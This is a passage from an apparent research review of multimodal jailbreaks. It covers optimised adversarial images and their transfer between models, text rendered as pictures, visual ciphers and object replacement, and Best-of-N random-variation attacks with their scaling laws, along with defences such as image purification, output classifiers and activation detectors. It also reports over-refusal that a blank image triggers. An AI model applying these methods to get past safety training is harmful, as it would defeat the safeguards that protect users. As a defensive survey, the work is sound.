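| Image with no limit on the changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text of 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

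The 66 sentences insulted two groups and the human race. They contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes, yet the image made the model produce more of both. Qi and colleagues compare this to *prompt tuning*, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input without changing its weights. On this view, the image moves the model into a generally harmful mode, much as a few examples in a prompt can establish a style.

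MiniGPT-4 was a weak test because it gave harmful answers to about half of the requests about violence even with the unaltered panda image. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 is a better test because it had much stronger safety training. When Qi and colleagues gave it 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, an image optimised on that model raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%.

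The optimised text in the last row had the same objective as the images and took about 12 times as much computation. It was less effective than the unlimited image in every category, and less effective than even the ordinary panda image on violence and crime. Qi and colleagues did not conclude that text is inherently safer, because a better text optimiser might narrow the gap.

### Weak attacks or robust models

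Vicuna resisted the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried, which could have been because its safety training was robust or because the optimisers were poor. To find out which, they needed problems known to have solutions. They ran up to a million short token sequences through GPT-2 and noted the rare ones that made it produce an unlikely next token. They then tested whether the optimisers could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed on more than two thirds.

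An optimiser that misses solutions known to exist can't show that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimiser would break models with safety training through text alone, and they offered their image results as further support. The image results are less direct evidence because an image can produce vectors that match no token in the vocabulary, which text can't do. They show that some vectors make the language model misbehave, but there might have been no text that would do the same.

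GCG appeared soon afterwards and confirmed the conjecture. Better optimisation only partly explains its success, since the older AutoPrompt did just as well on Vicuna in Zou and colleagues' tests. They tried to make the model begin by agreeing to the user's request, which is probably much easier than making it produce a toxic phrase unrelated to the conversation. The optimiser mattered more on Llama 2, where AutoPrompt fell far behind GCG.

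### Whether the images transfer

The attacks described so far required the target's weights. An attacker without them has to optimise the image on open models, known as *surrogates*, and hope that it also works on the target. Qi and colleagues found some evidence of this among their three models. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised toxic continuations on InstructBLIP from 34.2% to 57.5%, and on the stronger LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9%. Those figures come from the best of four images for each pair of models and measure toxic language, not compliance with refused requests.

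In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on any other, including models with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on every model outside the group.

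Schaeffer and colleagues did find transfer between closely related models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the attacked model scored about 87.5%. When they built other models from the same starting weights but added training data, the image raised those models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. It also worked to some extent on later versions of the attacked model, although the effect faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% for no attack. An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target model raised the target's score to near the maximum. However, no image transferred to one model that began from the same weights but had an extra stage of training for the network connecting its encoder to its language model.

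Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fail to transfer because there are so many possible images to choose from. They used images of 512 × 512 pixels, which allow roughly 10 to the power 2,000,000 possibilities, and jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. If many images jailbreak all eight models, little would steer the search toward one that also jailbreaks a ninth. They stressed that they had not shown transfer to be impossible.

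In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation. All language models take the same text as input, but each represents it internally with its own vectors. They argue that an image acts like a direct change to those vectors, so an image tuned to one model's vectors has little effect on another model.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a network computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is a vector of *H* numbers representing the input and *w* is a list of weights. A second network can compute exactly the same function with a rotated representation, *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), and weights *Q*ᵀ*w* to match. Any change to the input *x* affects both networks equally. Adding a vector δ to the representation changes the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ. If *Q* is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely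 to go the wrong way as the right way, and for the attack that works best on the first network its average size, relative to the first effect, is about

√(2 / π*H*)

For *H* = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues also used GCG to optimise text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The suffixes' success rates on 14 other models ranged from 0% to 100%. This fits their account, since text transferred between some models where images had not. But developers train real models on similar data and often start from similar encoders, so the models are not random rotations of one another. Gupta and colleagues found that images did transfer when the models' representations were closely aligned, and two studies from 2026 suggest that real models are more aligned than the earlier failures to transfer images implied.

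Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, restricted the freedom that Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed. Their method, UltraBreak, randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during optimisation and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers close in meaning to the target instead of requiring exact words. They optimised a single image on one small open model, Qwen2-VL, and added instructions to each request to give steps and begin the answer with set wording.

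That wording is itself a jailbreak attempt, so the image's effect has to be measured against the text alone. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' work, the text alone succeeded about a quarter of the time on average across four other open models. Adding an image optimised without the restrictions raised this to only 30%, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted, while adding one optimised with them raised it to 58%. The second image's effect varied between models. It added less than two percentage points on a version of LLaVA, where the text alone already succeeded on 91% of requests, but raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.4% to 36%.

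The attack had modest results on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Average success rose from 20% with no attack to 32%, and some of the increase may be due to the added wording. Claude 3 Haiku went from 6% to 16%, which would be five more answers if the sample was about 50 requests, a size that fits the percentages. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. They also found that the attack generally transferred less well to larger models.

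*One Attack to Fool Them All*, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026), reported far stronger transfer for another purpose. Its method, O-Attack, makes a model misperceive a picture, for instance by describing a market scene that is not there, but does not make it answer forbidden requests. The attack optimises the image on three versions of CLIP, an open model trained to match pictures with captions, so that CLIP's internal vectors for the image resemble those for a target picture and its description. Earlier attacks compared only the vectors from CLIP's last layer. O-Attack compares those from several late layers, randomly disables parts of the network during the search, and penalises images that suit one version of CLIP better than another.

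O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, without querying those models during the search. An earlier method using the same three encoders succeeded 29.1%, 42.8% and 38.2% of the time. The commercial models' encoders are evidently similar enough to CLIP that an image altered to mislead CLIP can also mislead them.

A likely reason for the difference is that every good encoder has to represent what a market looks like, whereas the vectors that stop a model from refusing may be specific to that model. Similarly, patterns resembling letters emerged in UltraBreak's images with the random shifts and rotations, and Cui and colleagues think these patterns transfer because many models learn to read text in pictures. How well altered images transfer therefore depends on what they are designed to do. Images that change what a model recognizes in a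 picture transfer well to recent commercial models, while those that unlock refused requests transfer in part to small models. Whether the latter work on the largest current models remains open.

### Open models, closed models and image cleaning

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer gains little from these attacks, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Companies that build public services on open models are more exposed. An outsider can download the same weights, optimise an image in private and send it to the service, or plant it where the service will retrieve it. Modifying the model before deployment may not protect the company. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, images kept part of their effect on most close relatives of the models they were optimised against, and those relatives resemble a company's fine-tuned copy of a public model.

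Attackers cannot access a closed model's gradients, and its operator can filter its answers. These filters can catch harmful text whether a typed suffix or an altered image caused it. They are much less useful against misperception, since a false description of a photograph need not contain anything forbidden. Nie and colleagues used misperception to get unsafe images past content moderation. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help and sometimes made the attack more effective.

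Operators of both kinds of model can also clean images before the encoder receives them. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to mask the attacker's pattern and then reconstructs a clean picture with an image generator. On MiniGPT-4, the image altered without limit had raised toxic continuations from 34.8% to 66.0%, and DiffPure brought them down to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on the amount of noise. The faintest perturbation had raised the figure to 53.6%. A medium amount of noise cut that to 37.5%, but the lighter and heavier settings left it near 50%. The best setting varied from image to image, and an operator would not know in advance which to use.

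These attacks were also not designed to survive cleaning. Qi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about DiffPure could design an attack that evades it. Resizing or slightly rotating an image takes less computation, but may do little against UltraBreak, which optimises its patterns to withstand those changes. Qi and colleagues also doubt that the main alternatives suit large language models. Training on altered images takes too much computation at that scale, and mathematical guarantees of robustness usually assume a small perturbation and a fixed list of possible answers. Cleaning also has to leave legible words intact if the assistant is to read scanned documents, so a harmful request written plainly in the picture would pass through it.

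## The same harmful request sent as text and as a picture

An attacker can also write a harmful request legibly in a picture, without computing gradients or having access to the model's weights. Two projects made this method well known in late 2023. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) turned forbidden instructions into images of text. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) paired harmful questions with images of the subject, the key words, or both. LLaVA-1.5, then the strongest open vision-language model, tended to refuse these questions when the image was unrelated and answer them when it was related.

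Such results show that a model can fail when a request arrives with a picture, but not that the picture causes the failure. These attacks usually change several things at once. They remove the harmful words from the typed message, disguise the request, and may include instructions to decode it before answering. Any of these changes could weaken a refusal even without a picture, as Base64 encoding did in Wei and colleagues' experiments. To isolate the picture's effect, a researcher needs a text version with the same disguise and instructions.

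### Four disguises in two forms

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built text versions of four picture attacks and tried both versions on six models. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models.

Their *visual cipher* replaces each word of a request with a symbol and shows the model a picture of the key. *Visual object replacement* replaces a dangerous object in a realistic scene with a harmless one, so the surroundings imply what the typed request leaves out. *Visual text replacement* does the same with a word on a book cover, poster or sign. The *visual riddle* implies a forbidden concept through analogies between pictures.

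The typed cipher uses invented words and a typed key. Both kinds of replacement have the same text version, a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaces the dangerous one. The typed riddles describe the analogies in words.

Azulay and colleagues tried each cipher and replacement request five times and counted a success if any attempt worked. For the riddles, they tried every combination of several candidate riddles, which can mean many more attempts, so the riddle figures are not comparable with the others. Three judge models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority label was used, and ties went to the lowest label. The judges were unanimous on 84.3% of 3,975 runs and split between refusal and compliance on only 24. Two of the judges were also target models, so they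 labelled some of their own answers, although neither could decide a vote alone.

The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. An attack was meant to count as successful only if the model fully complied, but the criteria in an appendix on visual text replacement also include partial compliance, so the percentages for that attack may be too high.

| Model | Cipher, typed | Cipher, pictured | Replacement, typed | Object replaced in picture | Word replaced in picture | Riddle, typed | Riddle, pictured |
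|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | not reported | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

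The table allows 23 comparisons between a picture and its text version. The picture succeeded more often in 11 and the text in 12, although the difference in two of those 12 was a single request. On Gemini 3 Flash, the pictured cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests and the typed cipher on 89.3%, so most of the weakness was to the cipher itself. Without the text version, the 97.5% could be mistaken for evidence of a serious fault in how the model handles images.

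Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case of a failure that depends on the picture. The pictured cipher worked on 65 of the 159 requests and the typed one on 17. The gap was widest for cybercrime, where the pictured cipher worked on 24 of 33 requests and the typed one on 2. There was no gap for misinformation. Across all attempts, Haiku refused about 95% of the typed ciphers and 46% of the pictured ones. It also misunderstood 37% of the pictured ones, so a model that read the symbols better might have complied more often. But Haiku accounts for most of the overall gap between the pictured and typed ciphers. Averaged over the other five models, the pictured cipher's success rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher.

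GPT-5.2 resisted both ciphers, though the pictured one succeeded on 13 requests, 11 of which concerned misinformation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally vulnerable to the two ciphers, but more than twice as vulnerable to the replacement pictures as to the replacement sentences. The replacement comparison is less exact than the cipher comparison, since a detailed scene may give more clues to the missing word than a few sentences do.

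Typed riddles worked better than pictured ones on all five models tested with both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to misreading, because an analogy is vaguer in pictures than in words. In their tally of the best combinations, Haiku's misunderstandings rose from 25.0% with text to 60.0% with pictures, and its compliance fell from 40.4% to 13.9%. Misreading probably explains only part of that fall, because Haiku complied with about 54% of the typed riddles it didn't misunderstand and 35% of the pictured ones. That calculation is rough because a model may also refuse a riddle it has not solved.

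Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to the same intent expressed in pictures. Their results support this for some models and some ways of disguising the request, but they don't support the broader claim that harmful requests usually work better as pictures than as text.

### The same words, typed and pictured

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) typed undisguised harmful prompts into three models, then sent the same words as an image, in black type on a white background with no accompanying text. They drew three samples of 140 prompts from a public dataset, translated them from English into six other languages, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that drew a harmful or inappropriate answer when sent as text and as an image.

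| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |

Sending the request as a picture worked better than typing it in 19 of the 21 cases. In English, however, the effect was small on two models, and the typed prompt worked better on Llama 4 Scout. Most of the large increases in success came in languages with less training data.

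Writing a harmful request in Valencian and sending it as a picture each lowered GPT-4.1 mini's refusal rate only slightly, but the two changes seem to reinforce each other. The model refused 87% of typed English prompts, 83% of typed Valencian prompts, 81% of English prompts sent as pictures and 51% of Valencian prompts sent as pictures. Mismatched generalisation would predict this, because few developers are likely to have trained a model to refuse harmful requests in pictures of Valencian text.

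Derner and Batistič also tried adding a well-known kind of jailbreak text as a system prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, this made the pictured prompts less effective in six languages, perhaps because the model detected the jailbreak, and made no difference in Slovenian. The study is limited because a single model judged the answers, the researchers only spot-checked the machine translations, and they ran no significance tests. The English increase on GPT-4.1 mini amounts to about six prompts in 140.

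Newer models are better at resisting harmful requests written in pictures, though not uniformly. Azulay and colleagues reran the FigStep attack with their own requests and judges. It succeeded on 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2, 10.1% of those to each Gemini model and 11.3% of those to the smaller Qwen model. But it succeeded on 49.1% of requests to the larger Qwen model and 45.9% of those to Claude Haiku 4.5, where it did better than any of the four new picture attacks. Attacks using the MM-SafetyBench images that contain only words succeeded on 5% or 6% of requests to Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the words were combined with a picture of the subject, the attacks succeeded on 60.8% of requests to Qwen3-VL-32B. These older attacks are weak against several current models, but the rerun included no models from 2023, so it doesn't measure how far their success rates have fallen.

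Tests also suggest that open models now often refuse harmful requests written in an image. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 472 harmful requests in various forms, including as typed text and as words in an image with a neutral typed message asking for the steps of the activity shown. For seven of the ten models, the refusal rates for these two forms differed by no more than about five percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.8% of the typed requests and 97.6% of the pictured ones. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the largest drop, from 79.2% to 61.7%. Li and colleagues had selected requests that models reliably refuse as text, so the two rates may not be as close for borderline requests.

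Every model refused photographs of harmful subjects less often than images of words sent with the same neutral message. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the photographs and 89.2% of the images of words. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a photograph leaves more doubt than a written request about what the user wants.

Models also tend to give typed words more weight than pictured ones when the two conflict. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested six models with 21 pairs of harmless instructions, such as to answer in French or in German. The models almost always followed an instruction given alone, whether it was typed or pictured. When the typed and pictured instructions conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed one about twice as often as the pictured one, and Kimi K2.6 about 300 times as often. The other four models fell in between. The paper uses this preference to defend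 against prompt injection by rendering text as images. This defence would give little protection against the attacks of Azulay and colleagues, in which the typed message tells the model to act on the picture.

### What a blank image does

*MM-SafetyBench* offered an early explanation for LLaVA-1.5's failures. Developers train the part of the model that connects images to language on data without safety examples. A picture related to the question activates this part, and the model fails to recognise the harm. With an unrelated picture, the language model dominates and refuses the request.

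In *VLM-GUARD* (2025), attaching even a blank image to 100 harmful questions raised the share that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered from 15% to 34%. *VLM-GUARD* attributes this to the *modality gap*, the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of a shared space. In a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA's activations, harmful and harmless questions formed fairly distinct groups without an image, but the groups were less distinct with the blank image attached.

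The proposed remedy borrows that distinction from the language model. Its developers recorded the activations for typed harmful and harmless questions and found the main directions along which the two differ. If *V* contains these directions as its rows, the method changes the model's activation *h* in selected layers to

*h*\* = *h* + α*g*(*h*V<sup>T</sup>V)

where *h*V<sup>T</sup>V is the part of *h* that lies along the directions, α sets the strength of the change, and *g* is 1 if the question appears harmful and 0 otherwise. This amplifies the warning signal that the image had muffled. The share of harmful questions answered with a blank image fell from 34% to 6%. On another 100 requests that needed both the image and the text to make sense, it fell from 72% to 6%, but adding a reminder to act responsibly brought that figure down to 10% without touching the activations. All these results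 come from one small open model released in 2023.

Newer models differ in how they react to a blank image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same white rectangle to every request and found that it made several models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of 100 harmless questions on sensitive subjects when they were sent as text alone, and 63% with the rectangle attached. Refusals rose from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rectangle also reduced Sonnet's harmful answers from 18% to none on a matched set of harmful requests. On Pixtral-12B, an open model, it raised harmful answers from 48% to 81%. They also rose on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as *VLM-GUARD* had found.

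A company's filters cannot fully explain the added caution. When Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on their own hardware with no filter, its refusal rate on the sensitive but harmless questions rose by 28 to 32 percentage points in three separate runs. The added caution also doesn't look like a sensible judgement that requests with images are riskier. On Flash-Lite, a black rectangle caused 22 points more refusals than a white one of the same size. Telling Sonnet that the image was a placeholder to ignore reduced refusals only from 64% to 52%.

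They also calculated when the extra caution would be worth its cost. If a share π of requests is harmful, it pays only when one harmful answer is at least

*k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (extra refusals of harmless requests / harmful answers prevented)

times as bad as one needless refusal. For Sonnet, the second factor is 51/18, or about 2.8. If one request in 100 is harmful, *k* is about 280. The calculation applies the rate for sensitive questions to all harmless traffic, though, and the rectangle barely affected Sonnet's answers to ordinary ones.

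These findings complicate comparisons between typed and pictured attacks. Azulay and colleagues' text versions had no image attached, so the difference between the two forms combines the effect of the picture's content with the effect of having a picture at all. If a model becomes cautious around images, that caution could hide some of the danger in the content. Testing the typed cipher with a blank image would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B, using harmful requests in four text encodings. Adding a blank image lowered the success rate for three encodings, by 10 and 12 points in the two clear cases. It raised the rate by 10 points for the fourth, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Even on one model, the effect of a blank image may depend on how the request is encoded.

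### Refusal inside the model

Li and colleagues searched the ten open models for neurons that cause refusals. They first looked for neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe ones that it answered. They then set each candidate to its average value on safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin its response with a refusal. After switching off the neurons that passed this test, they repeated the search twice to find others that had begun to cause refusals in their place.

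With typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, or about one in 10,000. With harmful photographs and a neutral question, it found between zero and nine, and switching those off had little consistent effect on new images. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals by an average of 43 points for typed harmful requests and by 20 points when only the photograph was harmful. The models therefore seem to refuse pictures partly through mechanisms that developed for text, which would explain why they do better when the picture contains readable words.

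Models may still have a separate mechanism for pictures. It could be spread over too many neurons for a search of individual neurons to find, and Li and colleagues did not examine the image encoders. Most of their harmful photographs came from one dataset. In some models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and had less effect on the decision to refuse.

At each layer of Qwen3-VL-32B, Azulay and colleagues measured how closely the model's activations aligned with a *refusal direction*, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Alignment in the later layers was strongest for harmful text, moderate for harmful pictures, and much weaker for both the pictured and the typed replacement attacks. The gap between undisguised text and undisguised pictures supports the idea that safety training carries over only partly from text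 to images. But disguising the request weakened alignment in both forms, so that effect is not specific to images.

The model still seems to identify what the disguise conceals. Using 20 pictures of dangerous objects and altered copies, Azulay and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B into the words those activations would make most likely. Words for danger remained prominent in the middle and later layers after a harmless object had replaced the dangerous one. The researchers suggest that the model may infer the forbidden meaning too late for its refusal mechanism to act on it. They call this evidence preliminary and did not test the explanation by changing the activations to see whether refusals returned.

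### Checking the answer instead of the picture

A useful answer is usually ordinary text, however the request arrives, so a guardrail that checks only the output does not have to decode ciphers or riddles. Azulay and colleagues tested this approach with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of the smaller Qwen model they attacked. It flagged most of the compliant answers produced by the visual cipher and few of the refusals. The researchers attribute the misses partly to the classifier's small size and partly to answers that their own judges had wrongly labelled as compliant.

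That test covered only the visual cipher, one of the four attacks. It compared harmful answers with refusals, so it does not show how often the classifier would interrupt an ordinary conversation about a picture. It also included no attempts to evade the classifier. An attacker might have the model reply in cipher too, and an exchange classifier like Anthropic's could probably decode that reply only if it also interpreted the image.

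*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) argues that input and output filters typically target specific attacks and generalise poorly to new ones. It proposes inspecting the model's activations before the model answers. One simple detector used LLaVA's activations on 414 harmless examples as a reference and flagged inputs whose activations were far from them. It would rank a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input 99.6% of the time for FigStep and 99.2% for MM-SafetyBench.

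Those figures flatter the detector. The harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as its training examples, so it could succeed by noticing anything unfamiliar, and such detectors wrongly flag many harmless inputs from other sources. The proposed improvement also learns from known attacks. It scores an input *x* as

*s*(*x*) = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

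An unfamiliar but harmless picture may be far from both groups, in which case the two distances largely cancel. This method requires access to the model's activations, so the company running the model can use it but a customer using a closed model cannot.

Derner and Batistič suggest a less resource-intensive measure, extracting any words from an image and passing them to the existing text filter. This should catch a FigStep image if the filter works in the language of the request. It might also catch harmful words in the key to a visual cipher, although the key mixes them with irrelevant ones. It would find nothing in a scene where a harmless object has replaced a dangerous one, because forbidden words appear only in the model's answer, not in the picture or the typed message.

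## Random variation and simple changes to text, images and speech

An attacker can take a plain harmful request, change it at random and send version after version until the model answers one. This takes less ingenuity than designing the visual ciphers and riddles. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the method on text, images and speech in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where *N* is the number of versions tried. The attack is *black-box*, meaning that it needs only the model's answers, and it doesn't use the result of one attempt to choose the next.

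### One method, three kinds of input

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench. For text, a program scrambled letters inside words, switched capitals at random and occasionally altered a character, leaving the request readable. For images, it drew the request in a random font, size, colour and position over coloured blocks. For speech, it took recordings of people reading the requests, changed their speed, pitch and volume, and mixed in noise, music or another voice. GPT-4o judged each answer, and the program moved on to the next request after the first harmful answer or after *N* attempts. The researchers then checked every flagged answer by hand and counted it as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

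The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt worked. A dash marks a combination that they did not test.

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Image, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 67 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 88 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64 | 46 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

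A single plain attempt had worked on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the conference version of the paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add that the attack also works on reasoning models such as o1. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures do not describe current ones. The researchers also switched off the Gemini models' optional safety filter for their tests, because an attacker would do the same.

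Image attacks were the least successful on every model. Speech attacks worked better than text attacks on both Gemini models but worse on GPT-4o, so no single input type was the most vulnerable across all models.

Each random change gives the model a slightly different input, which occasionally gets a harmful answer, but it does not disguise the request as a cipher does. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful versions again, the models gave harmful answers only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The researchers found no pattern linking particular changes to particular requests. Variation still helped, since 500 varied text attempts got harmful answers to about 24% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.5 times as many as 500 repetitions of the unaltered request. It also worked when the randomness in the model's choice of words was set to a minimum, although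 the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro then fell by 27.7 percentage points.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same probability *p* of success, whatever happened on the others. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.1%, one attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. The first row of the next table applies this formula to requests that all have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. The other rows give Hughes and colleagues' results for text.

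| | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

The success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro started close to the calculated figure and finished at half of it. The real curves are flatter because requests differ in difficulty, and once the easy ones have succeeded, further progress depends on the hard ones. If a third of the requests had a 10% chance of success per attempt, a third had 0.1% and a third had 0.001%, then after 100 attempts the attacker would have broken nearly all of the first group and few of the others, for an overall success rate of 37%. The rate would be 55% after 1,000 attempts and 70% after 10,000, which is much more like the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

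Hughes and colleagues found that a *power law* described most of their curves well:

−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and form of input. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.887 at 100 attempts and 0.467 at 1,000, so a tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by 0.53 (*b* is about 0.28). If the same happens again, it falls to 0.246 at 10,000 attempts. This corresponds to an ASR of 78%, which is what the researchers observed. Their forecasts, fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, missed the final ASR by 4.6 percentage points on average.

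In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data to explain the power law. They found that the chance of failing on any one request falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for independent attempts predicts. Averaging over requests produces a power law only if the share of requests with a very small *p* also follows one, in proportion to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. When *b* is below 1, requests are concentrated near *p* = 0. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard requests, since every request succeeded within the attempts allowed.

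The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran similar attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and argues that *b* rises slowly with *N* instead of staying constant. Biroli's alternative, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, also predicted the results at 10,000. Most of these tests added noise to the model's embeddings, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do, but a smaller test with altered characters gave similar results. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli thinks this could be an effect of small test sets, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve has to follow that request's own exponential.

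If *b* rises, a power law fitted to a short test will understate what an attacker can achieve with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues underestimated the attack's success on the models where it worked best. They attribute part of the error to their forecasting method, which assumed that any request that had not yet succeeded never would.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly calls 0.1% of refusals harmful would, after 1,000 attempts per request, report a jailbreak on 63% of the requests that the model had refused every time. Hughes and colleagues removed such errors from their results by hand, but each false alarm had already ended the search on that request, so their totals for large *N* are probably too low.

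An ASR from repeated attempts therefore means little without *N*. The same attack on GPT-4o has an ASR of 42% at 50 attempts and 89% at 10,000. If either figure were compared with the ASR of an attack that had one try per request, the difference would reflect the number of attempts as much as the attacks themselves.

### Do the baselines in *Beyond Text* support its claims?

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), who work at the security company Enkrypt AI, report in *Beyond Text* that a single simple change can be enough to jailbreak a model. They tested four models with images (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o) and three with speech (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o). Some images were in the style of FigStep, others split the key words across several small pictures, and a third kind contained only the dangerous phrase, while the rest of the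 request stayed in the typed message. For speech, a synthetic voice read each request, and a program then added an echo or changed the pitch, speed or volume.

Typed requests almost never succeeded, and the paper reports a 0% rate for GPT-4o. The split pictures succeeded up to 89% of the time on the Llama 4 models for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Speech with an echo succeeded 75% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on the audio version of GPT-4o.

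The contrast between 0% and 74% is weaker than it looks. Kumar and colleagues describe a typed baseline only for the models they tested with images. For GPT-4o, that baseline came from an August 2024 version, while the spoken requests went to an October 2024 audio preview, so the two results differ in model as well as form of input. The Gemini models have no typed baseline.

Comparing plain and altered speech on the same model is fairer. On the audio version of GPT-4o, plain speech succeeded on 25% of the weapons requests and speech with an echo on 74%. With 100 requests in each group, chance can't explain that gap. The gap is surprising because Hughes and colleagues had found that echoes made little difference on older models and that no single change to a recording added more than about five points. In Kumar and colleagues' set of general harmful requests, most of the altered recordings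 succeeded less than 10% of the time. For GPT-4o's audio version, the large effect seems limited to the weapons requests, which the team had generated with other language models.

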